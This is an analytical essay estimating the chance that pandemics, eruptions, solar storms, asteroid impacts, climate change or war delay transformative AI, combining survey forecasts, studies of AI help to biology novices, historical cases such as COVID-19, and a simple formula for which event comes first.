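Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal poll of participants at a conference in Oxford. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100, and a 30% chance that an engineered one would. For at least a billion deaths, the medians were 5% for a natural pandemic and 10% for an engineered one. For human extinction, they were 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results with a grain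 of salt, partly because the results excluded people who didn't answer, some of whom may have meant zero.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced lower near-term estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a median probability of 3% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity by 2050, and the same for a natural one. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts considered biological catastrophe less likely than nuclear or AI catastrophe.

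In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Its paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in experiments. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran a joint test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

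*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the risk into steps, using past attacks and expert judgement. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker could rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan. That increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, so the average epidemic in the model kills about 1.4 million people.

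| Source | Event | Forecast | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Engineered pandemic kills at least 1 million | 30% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Same | Engineered pandemic kills at least 1 billion | 10% by 2100 | 0.1% |
| 2022 tournament, cited by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Engineered pandemic kills at least 1% of humanity | 3% by 2050 | 0.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.3% |
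| Same, if AI matches top virologists | Same | 1.5% in 2028 | 1.5% |

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far too small to count as a global catastrophe and would be unlikely to affect AI development. If human-caused epidemics varied in size the way natural ones do on Marani's curve, about one in twenty of those with more than 100,000 deaths would reach ten million. The Institute's figures of 0.3% and 1.5% a year would then fall to about 0.015% and 0.08% for epidemics of that size. This is only a rough guide, since an attacker might choose an especially dangerous pathogen or, more likely, fail to start an epidemic at all.

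### Whether AI actually helps novices

Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much language models help people with little training in biology, and reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and programming problems. Novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts also took, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and less time. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

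*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Participants worked for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory on standard tasks that are also relevant to virology. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing human cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and generally got further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

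Four successes against five is very little data. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for success rates of 19% and 40%. Because the actual rates were lower, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success did not show that a participant could carry out a complete project alone.

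The other limitation is that the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found when they reviewed participants' conversations with the AI systems in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Bad instructions, which better models can correct, may therefore explain some of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill. Another trial is needed to find out whether better advice is enough to get novices through the practical work.

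Forecasters had expected AI to help more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists before the results came out. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. When 65 of them learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

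The first survey took place after o3 had matched the virologists, but its median was 0.3%, far below the 1.5% that the earlier experts had estimated for the risk once an AI did so. The respondents were different, and the later definition was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. Even so, 1.5% is probably too high as an estimate of the current risk. Experts still disagree very widely, with the middle half of the first answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

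Safeguards could keep the risk down. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also secured their models and DNA suppliers had to screen orders. It looks doubtful that models will be secured. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that models anyone can download and modify are now comparable to the best commercial ones, and that removing their safeguards is cheap and easy. An attacker would still face many practical obstacles that RAND's tests did not cover. There has been some progress on screening DNA orders. Homeland Security Newswire listed new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA in November 2026.

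AI models designed for biological research may soon replace chatbots as the main concern. According to a summary of a New York Times analysis on the Greek news site Enikos, Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy considers chatbots' net effect on present risk relatively limited; that may change as biological models improve, some trained directly on genetic data. Such models would mostly help people who already have laboratories and training, a group that the trial with novices did not test. They could also speed up vaccines and treatments, so their overall effect on pandemic deaths is uncertain.

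### COVID-19 as a test case

A war can destroy chip factories and data centres, whereas a pandemic leaves them intact but workers fall ill or stay at home, governments close borders, and customers change what they buy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a severe pandemic to delay AI by causing a recession, cutting investment in chip factories, disrupting chip supplies, killing important researchers and making the others less productive. COVID-19 was a mild test of all five effects.

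Worldwide chip sales grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, from $412 billion in 2019 to $440 billion in 2020 and $556 billion in 2021, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Higher prices explain part of the increase, but the industry also shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips in 2021. The shortage of 2020 to 2022 happened despite this growth. Carmakers cancelled orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected a long slump, while people working from home bought laptops and companies bought servers. When car sales recovered, other customers had taken the manufacturing capacity. A winter storm in Texas and a factory fire in Japan then made the shortage worse, and carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned.

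Most of the chips that carmakers lacked were cheap ones from older production lines. AI developers needed different chips, and they got more of them each year. Nvidia's revenue from data centres was $3.0 billion in the financial year ending January 2020, $6.7 billion the next year and $10.6 billion the year after. Some of the first increase came from its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

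Training compute did not stop growing either. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, which it trained with about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. It probably did most of the training before the lockdowns, so later models are better evidence. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, eight times as many. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and outsiders estimate that its training took around 2 × 10^25 operations. The pandemic may have delayed this growth by some months, which would be hard to detect from so few models, but it did not cause a long interruption.

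Researchers lost working time during the COVID-19 pandemic, though those in AI probably lost less than most. Kyle Myers and colleagues, in *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (2020), surveyed about 4,500 senior researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Research time fell by 30% to 40% in laboratory subjects such as biochemistry, and least in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where people can work from home. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to about 9,500 in 2020 and remained above 9,000 in 2021. The 2020 deadline came only a few months into the pandemic, but most of the work for the 2021 papers was done during it.

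Investment rose too. TSMC increased its capital spending from $15 billion in 2019 to $17 billion in 2020 and $30 billion in 2021. Low interest rates and large government spending programmes encouraged technology investment generally. The chip shortage was also one reason the United States subsidised domestic fabs through the CHIPS Act.

None of this shows what would have happened without the pandemic. AI might have advanced slightly faster, or slightly slower because remote work would not have increased demand for computing. Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether the pandemic sped up or slowed down AI, so the effect was probably small. COVID-19 was also, in some ways, less disruptive to AI development than most pandemics would be. It mainly killed old people, Taiwan kept infections very low in 2020, and the first vaccines arrived within a year.

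### A pandemic ten or a hundred times as deadly

A pandemic with ten times the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 would kill about 150 million people, or nearly 2% of humanity. The 1918 pandemic killed a similar share, based on the estimate of 32 million deaths that Marani and colleagues use. A pandemic with a hundred times the excess deaths would kill 1.5 billion people, almost a fifth of humanity. If each pandemic lasted two years, Marani's curve would put the annual chance at about 0.17% for the first and 0.03% for the second, but the second figure is extrapolated far beyond the data.

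There is little evidence about what would happen to AI development in the first case and almost none in the second. Industrial economies kept running during the 1918 influenza pandemic, which suggests that losing 2% of the population need not stop production. But their factories did not depend on a worldwide network of specialised suppliers. The 1918 influenza also killed many young adults, so a similar disease would hit the workforce harder than COVID-19 did.

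This paragraph is inference. In a pandemic ten times as deadly as COVID-19, staff absences would probably disrupt chip factories (fabs) more than deaths would. Automated systems move the wafers, but engineers have to maintain the machines, and suppliers have to deliver gases, chemicals and spare parts. A wafer spends around three months in production, so a stoppage of a few weeks would spoil some of the wafers in progress and delay the rest. Governments would have strong reasons to keep fabs open, as many did during COVID-19, and staff could live on site or work in separate teams, but frightened employees might still refuse to come in. Output would probably fall for months, perhaps for a year or two, while data centres kept running on the chips they already had.

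In a pandemic a hundred times as deadly, the loss of tacit knowledge would become serious. Suppose a production step depends on 20 specialists whom nobody can quickly replace, each with the same chance of dying as everyone else. The chance that all 20 survive is 67% at a death rate of 2%, but under 2% at a death rate of 19%, which would kill about four of them on average. A company could train replacements if enough experienced people remained to teach them, but many teams at many suppliers would be trying to recover at once.

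Electricity, water and food would matter before chips did. Power stations, grid control rooms and water treatment plants rely on small numbers of trained operators. If many of them died or stopped coming to work, blackouts could shut down undamaged data centres. Governments would probably send the remaining engineers to hospitals, food supply and the grid rather than to AI projects. But once basic services were secure, the shortage of workers would give survivors an unusually strong reason to automate. A delay of several years seems likely in this case, and one of decades is possible if services collapse in the countries that make chips.

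Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 5% chance that natural pandemics delay transformative AI past 2043, and another 5% for engineered ones. They put the chance of a natural pandemic like that of 1918 at 18%, so about one in four such pandemics would have to cause a delay that long. That fraction is plausible if transformative AI would otherwise arrive shortly before 2043, as they assumed. If the chance of such a pandemic is 0.25% a year, the current rate, rather than 1%, the same fraction implies little more than a 1% chance of a delay from natural pandemics over 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect transformative AI within five or ten years to reduce their derailment estimates substantially.

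## Volcanic eruptions, solar storms and asteroid impacts

Natural disasters other than disease add little to the chance that a catastrophe delays transformative AI within the next 25 years. Very large volcanic eruptions and extreme solar storms may be about as likely as a nuclear catastrophe, but most would harm AI development far less. Supereruptions and large asteroid impacts could damage industry worldwide, but they are extremely rare.

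RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers supervolcanoes, asteroids, AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but not solar storms. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote it for the US Department of Homeland Security after Congress required such an assessment. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay constant or fall over the next decade, whereas human activity appears to be raising the risk from climate change, war and pandemics.

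### Magnitude 7 eruptions

*Huge volcanic eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022), a commentary in the journal Nature, urged governments to prepare for large eruptions. According to the University of Cambridge, Lara Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six, based on ice cores. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the mass erupted. A magnitude 7 eruption throws out about 100 billion tonnes, and a magnitude 8 eruption throws out ten times as much. The last magnitude 7 eruption was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815.

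Polar ice preserves sulphate from past eruptions in datable layers. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, compared three cores from Greenland with three from Antarctica, because sulphate at both poles indicates an eruption with worldwide effects. In about 43,000 years of usable record, they found 69 eruptions that affected the climate more than Tambora did. That is 1.6 per thousand years, or a 15% chance per century, which is probably the source of the one-in-six figure.

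A later estimate is half as high. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) used a single, much longer Antarctic record and calibrated its sulphate peaks against eruptions of known size. They found 0.78 eruptions of magnitude 7 or more per thousand years, or about a one-in-thirteen chance per century. Deposits on land give almost the same rate, 0.8, with a range of 0.48 to 1.47.

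The two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues ranked eruptions by their effect on the climate, which depends on how much sulphur is released, and that doesn't closely follow the mass erupted. The eruption of Samalas in 1257 had the same magnitude as Tambora's but released 119 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, compared with Tambora's 56 million. The lower rate is therefore the better estimate of how often magnitude 7 eruptions occur, but the higher one is more relevant to harvests.

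A powerful eruption can cool the climate by lifting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, above the rain that would soon wash it out. There it turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, called sulphate aerosols, which reflect sunlight and can stay up for several years. Pinatubo, in the Philippines, released about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991, and the world then cooled by about 0.5°C for a year.

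Harvests then fall for two main reasons. Cooler summers shorten the growing season, so grain in colder regions may not ripen before the first frost. Rainfall also drops, because less water evaporates from cooler seas and the land cools faster than the sea, which weakens the monsoon. Willis and colleagues report that the Asian and African monsoons can bring less rain for one or two summers. The year after Tambora erupted, snow fell in New England in June, and crops failed there and in much of western Europe.

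A magnitude 7 eruption today would probably affect AI first by reducing investment, as food prices rose and the world economy weakened. It would disrupt chip supply first only if it happened near chip factories or their suppliers. Japan makes many of the materials that chip factories use, and the Kikai volcano, off its southern island of Kyushu, had an eruption of this size about 7,300 years ago. Ash could also delay chips and spare parts that travel by air. In 2010 the far smaller eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, stopped air traffic over Europe for several days.

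### Supereruptions

A supereruption has a magnitude of at least 8. The most recent known one happened at Taupō, in New Zealand, about 26,000 years ago.

Estimates of the rate of the largest eruptions have risen as geologists have allowed for deposits that have eroded or not been found. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004) puts the average interval at 45,000 to 714,000 years. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues) puts it at 17,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000. Lin and colleagues found three eruptions with at least Taupō's effect on the climate, or one every 14,300 years. Willis and colleagues settled on about 15,000 years, or a yearly chance of 0.0067%.

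Even if the count of three eruptions is right, it is so small that the average interval could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 70,000 years. Nobody has found deposits on land from the other two eruptions, so they may have been smaller but rich in sulphur. Wolff and colleagues found that large eruptions of all kinds happened at a nearly constant rate for 200,000 years, so the popular idea that the world is overdue for a supereruption has no basis.

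The damage from a supereruption would depend heavily on its location. Flows of hot gas and rock would kill nearly everyone within about 100 km, and ash would spread for thousands of kilometres. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption in the central United States could destroy perhaps 95% of the country's maize and soybeans. The country produces 32% of the world's maize and 28% of its soybeans. Ash can also foul electrical and water equipment and make it overheat, so AI companies would first lose data centres in the affected region. Chip factories in East Asia could keep working until food supplies or trade failed.

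Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people worldwide, mostly through hunger, but they have little confidence in this range. It rests partly on estimates that the eruption would put 1 to 10 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. From ice cores, Lin and colleagues estimate much less for Taupō, at 382 million tonnes of aerosol. They calculate that Taupō reduced the energy reaching the Earth's surface and lower atmosphere by 13.2 watts per square metre, only twice as much as Tambora did, although it threw out more than ten times the mass. One reason is that droplets in a dense cloud merge into larger ones, which reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. A supereruption might therefore cause several terrible harvests without ending industrial production, though one with much more sulphur could still cause a collapse.

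### Solar storms

The strongest magnetic storm on record disrupted telegraphs in Europe and North America in September 1859. It is called the Carrington event, after the astronomer who saw the solar flare that preceded it. Such a storm begins when the Sun throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through the ground and long power lines.

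Those currents enter and leave the grid through the earth connections of large transformers, which raise and lower its voltage. Engineers design transformers for alternating current, which completes 50 or 60 back-and-forth cycles a second. The induced current changes over minutes, so it affects a transformer much as direct current would. It magnetises the iron core in one direction until, for part of each cycle, the core cannot be magnetised any further. The magnetic field then spreads into the surrounding metal and heats it. If this goes on long enough, the insulation burns and the transformer fails.

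Transformers in this state also draw extra power and distort the supply, which can shut down a grid before much equipment burns out. This happened in Quebec in March 1989, when six million people lost electricity for about nine hours. A quick blackout may limit the damage, since transformers are in much less danger when switched off.

A severe solar storm could destroy large transformers, which are slow to replace because manufacturers build them to order and some weigh hundreds of tonnes. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at about two and a half years, and the loss of many transformers at once would lengthen it. Experts disagree about how many would fail. A 2008 report from the US National Academies included an estimate that an extreme storm could endanger more than 300 large American transformers. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability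 Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, considered a widespread blackout with limited damage more likely.

Published probabilities of another Carrington-size storm also differ widely:

| Estimate | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Peter Riley, 2012 | 12% |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.70% (95% interval 0.0–11.6%) |
| Moriña and colleagues, 2019 | 0.46–1.88% |

The second figure comes from *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, in which the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy raised its earlier estimate of 0.33%. The third comes from *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (2019), in which Moriña, Serra and colleagues modelled the time between storms above a given strength.

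The estimates differ mainly because researchers chose different curves. The standard index of storm strength goes back only to 1957, and no storm since then has matched the Carrington event, so every estimate extends a curve beyond the data. Riley used a power law, under which doubling the strength always divides the frequency by the same factor. Under a curve with a thinner tail, that factor grows with storm strength, so extreme storms soon become very rare. The 2017 paper *Extreme geomagnetic storms* fitted both kinds of curve to the same data. It put the chance of a Carrington-size storm at about 10% per decade with a power law and 3% with a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail.

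Open Philanthropy argues that Riley had too little reason to assume a power law. But the historical record doesn't rule out his figure of 12% per decade. At that rate, there would be about a 12% chance of no such storm in the 167 years since 1859, and some researchers think a storm in May 1921 was nearly as strong. A rate of 1% to 3% per decade seems a reasonable guess, with 10% unlikely but possible.

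A solar storm would first disrupt the electricity supply, and with it existing data centres. Backup generators usually have fuel for a day or two, and after a short blackout developers could resume training from saved copies of their models. Taiwan is fairly close to the magnetic equator, where induced currents are usually weaker, so its chip factories are less exposed than data centres in North America and northern Europe. If many grid transformers burned out, new data centres would have to compete with cities and hospitals for replacements, which could delay AI development in the worst-hit regions by a year or more.

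### Asteroid impacts

According to Willis and colleagues, an asteroid about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, hits Earth roughly every 100 years on average. The average interval is 100,000 years for asteroids about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, and 10 million years for those about 3 km across, which would cause worldwide devastation. Most small asteroids explode over oceans or thinly populated land, so the chance that one destroys a city is far below 1% a year.

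For large asteroids, astronomers can do better than a long-run average. They photograph an asteroid on several nights, calculate its orbit and project the orbit forward. If none of the known asteroids is on course to hit Earth, only the undiscovered ones still matter, and the remaining risk is

long-run rate × (1 − share already found).

Surveys have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, and none of those found will hit Earth in the next century. If surveys have found the same share of 3 km asteroids, the yearly risk of one hitting Earth falls from one in 10 million to one in 200 million. The risk from medium-sized asteroids has fallen less, because surveys have found fewer than half of the asteroids wider than 140 metres. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to rule out in advance, because astronomers may see one only about a year before it arrives.

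New observations can also show whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth. In early 2025 the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero after astronomers had tracked it for longer. No comparable observation can rule out a war or an eruption decades ahead, so the risk of an impact has the tightest bounds of all. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer also concluded that, over periods shorter than 100,000 years, explosive eruptions are considerably more frequent than impacts of similar energy.

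A small or medium-sized asteroid would affect AI only by destroying something nearby, such as a cluster of chip factories. A very large one would first threaten the world's food supply by filling the air with dust.

### Climate change

Climate change is unlikely to stop AI development by itself in the next 25 years. Willis and colleagues think 2°C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic for some places but not for the whole world. They put the chance of more than 4°C at under 1%. Warming is also gradual enough for companies to move or adapt data centres and factories.

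Over the coming decades, climate change would probably affect AI mainly by making other crises worse. If a drought had already emptied grain stores, poor harvests after a volcanic eruption would be more dangerous. Shortages of food or water can also aggravate conflicts, and warming drives animals into new areas, where they may pass diseases to people. Chip factories are somewhat exposed to drought because they use large amounts of very pure water. During Taiwan's severe drought in 2021, TSMC brought in water by lorry.

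### How these hazards compare with war and pandemics

The next table compares the hazards in rough order of the threat they pose to AI development. It assumes constant yearly rates, and the asteroid figures are long-run averages that do not account for surveys.

| Hazard | Chance per year | In 5 years | In 25 years | First loss to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 4–5% | about 20% | no estimate | New chips |
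| Nuclear war that kills over 10 million | 0.05–0.24% | 0.2–1.2% | 1–6% | Depends on the targets |
| Pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu | 0.25% | 1.2% | 6% | Workers |
| Carrington-size solar storm | 0.05–1.3% | 0.2–6% | 1–27% | Electricity |
| Magnitude 7 eruption | 0.08–0.16% | 0.4–0.8% | 2–4% | Investment |
| Supereruption | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.2% | Nearby data centres, then food |
| 300-metre asteroid | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.03% | Whatever is nearby |
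| 3 km asteroid | 0.00001% | 0.00005% | 0.0003% | Food |

The ranking is a judgement, because the probability of an event does not determine how much delay it would cause. War over Taiwan ranks first over a five-year period because it is likely and would, in effect, target the place where the chips are made. A magnitude 7 eruption is about as likely as a nuclear catastrophe, but it would leave nearly all factories and data centres standing.

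The solar storm is the hardest of these risks to rank. At Riley's rate, it would be much more likely than a nuclear catastrophe, but most such storms might cause only short blackouts. If the rate is 2% per decade and one storm in ten destroys enough electrical transformers to delay AI by a year, the chance of such a delay within 25 years would be about 0.5%, less than half of even the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war.

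## The chance that a catastrophe comes before transformative AI

Suppose catastrophes severe enough to disrupt AI development happen at a rate of 0.5% a year. The chance that one comes before transformative AI is about 3.5% if the median wait for transformative AI is five years, and about 15% if it is 25 years. The chance therefore depends about as much on the AI timeline as on the rate of catastrophes. A war over Taiwan could come before transformative AI even if timelines are short.

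### A race between two dates

A catastrophe comes first at time t if it strikes at t and transformative AI has not yet arrived. Adding up this chance over all possible times gives

P = ∫ f(t) × S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

Here f(t) is the probability density for the date of the first catastrophe, so f(t) × dt is the chance that it happens in a short interval dt around time t. S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by t, assuming no catastrophe prevents or delays it. The formula treats the date of the first catastrophe and the date AI would arrive as independent.

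In the simplest case both events have constant yearly rates, λ for the catastrophe and μ for transformative AI. Then f(t) = λe^(−λt) and S(t) = e^(−μt), and the integral becomes

P = λ / (λ + μ).

AI forecasters usually give a median date instead of a rate. If the median wait is m years, then μ = ln 2 / m. A median of ten years gives a μ of 6.93% a year, so with λ at 0.5% a year, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 0.5 / (0.5 + 6.93), or 6.7%.

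| Catastrophe rate per year | Median wait of 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 15% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 13% | 27% |

The lowest rate is within the surveys' range for a nuclear war that kills more than ten million people. Adding a pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu raises the rate to between 0.3% and 0.5% a year. A rate of 1% allows for engineered pandemics, severe solar storms and errors in the surveys. Superforecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that an invasion comes before transformative AI is 22% if the median time to transformative AI is five years, and 37% if it is ten. The superforecasters' forecast only ran to 2030, so applying it over 25 years would be guesswork.

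When λ is much smaller than μ, P is roughly λ times the average wait for AI. The table includes catastrophes that would barely affect AI. An estimate of the chance that a catastrophe delays AI should replace λ with the rate of catastrophes that would cause a delay. If half of all catastrophes would do so, that rate is λ / 2.

The results for long waits also depend on hazard rates decades from now. With λ at 0.5% and a median wait of 25 years, half of the 15% chance comes from catastrophes more than 21 years away, and nobody has good evidence that today's rates will still apply then.

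### Which AI forecasts match which column

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives some of the shortest prominent forecasts. One is for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030, and both have since moved their dates slightly earlier. An Automated Coder falls well short of transformative AI because it concerns only one occupation. The group also forecasts a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

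On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030 as of late October 2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Somebody must have built, tested and announced the system, but it need not have changed the economy. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition as too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too lenient because it does not require long independent projects or new scientific insights. An AI could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

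The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. The median forecast for the year when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as human labour, so an AI could qualify even if it were too expensive to replace many workers.

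The five-year column therefore suits someone who accepts the Metaculus date and expects AI to transform the economy almost at once, and the ten-year column suits someone who allows several more years for adoption. The 25-year column is close to the panel's median, but the panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the expert median to roughly 2057, by simple interpolation, and raises the chance in the table's middle row from 15% to 18%.

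Both Metaculus and the panel asked when AI will arrive, without telling forecasters to assume no disruptions. Some forecasters may have chosen later dates because they feared a war. Using those dates in the formula would count part of the risk twice, though the error is probably small. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

### When constant rates mislead

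A median doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Suppose λ is 0.5% and three forecasters all give transformative AI a median wait of ten years. The first is certain that it will take exactly ten years, which gives a 4.9% chance that a catastrophe comes first. The second assumes a constant rate, which gives 6.7%. The third thinks the median is either 5 years or 25, with equal probability, depending on whether current methods are enough. The overall median is still about ten years, but the chance rises to 9.4% because a late arrival leaves much more time for a catastrophe.

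Actual forecasts tend to resemble the third person's. In the AI Futures Project's later update, Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That is roughly 25% a year until 2030 and about 13% a year afterwards. The drop makes sense, since a breakthrough that hasn't happened by the expected date is probably harder than people thought. The Metaculus forecast also has a longer tail than a constant rate would produce. A constant rate with the same median would put the upper quartile in late 2034, two years earlier than in the forecast. The table probably understates the risk for someone who accepts either forecast.

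The hazard rate may also rise as transformative AI approaches, for example if a rival country considers attacking before it is overtaken. Suppose the rate is normally 0.5% a year but reaches 2% in the last three years before transformative AI would have arrived. If the median time to transformative AI is five years, the chance that a catastrophe comes first doubles from 3.5% to 7%. With a 25-year median, it rises from 15% to 19%. The increase is about 3.5 percentage points in both cases because the dangerous years come just before transformative AI, whether it arrives early or late. Shorter timelines therefore reduce the ordinary risk of catastrophe much more than this extra risk.

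Overlapping risks have the opposite effect. If different kinds of catastrophe are independent, their rates add up. But an invasion of Taiwan could lead to a nuclear war, and only the invasion would count as the first catastrophe. The combined rate is therefore between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates. If the rate is 0.24% for nuclear war and 0.25% for a pandemic like 1918's, the combined rate is between 0.25% and 0.49%.

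History suggests that the overlap is considerable. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay that compiles death tolls from past wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters, notes that many of the worst events had several causes. For example, famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death, and political unrest over famine helped start the Taiping Rebellion in China. Because disasters cluster in this way, a decade without a catastrophe is more likely than the sum of the rates implies, but several disasters together could delay AI longer.

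### The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

The paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is the fullest published attempt to include disasters in an AI forecast. They estimate the chance that AI will do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, multiplying ten probabilities that are each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for transformative AGI | 60% |
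| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past that date. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails transformative AI, and so a 70% chance that it does not. Most of the 40% comes from the risk of a conflict between China and Taiwan. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median chance of 14% that such a conflict would cause at least 100 deaths within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the risk would stay constant, which gave them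 36% over 15 years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite a much higher figure of 71%, which has a weak basis. They took three polls of international relations experts, in which about 8% of respondents on average predicted fighting within a year, treated that share as a yearly probability, and extended it over 15 years. But the share of experts who predict a war need not equal the chance of war, because the other 92% might think it nearly impossible, or only slightly less likely than not.

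Before allowing for the effects of AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards about 30% for war over Taiwan and 10% for a world war. They say they then raised the estimate substantially, to 40%, because a country on the way to transformative AI would threaten its rivals. But if the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 37% even before that adjustment. Unless they assumed a large overlap between the two, their 40% includes very little extra risk from AI.

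There is an estimated 60% chance that no war, pandemic or depression derails progress toward transformative AI by 2043. Leaving out these three risks would raise the final estimate for transformative AI by that date only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The estimate is low mainly because the probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1%. The same disaster estimates would matter much more to someone confident about the technology. If everything else had a 90% chance of going well by 2043, they would reduce the total to 54%.

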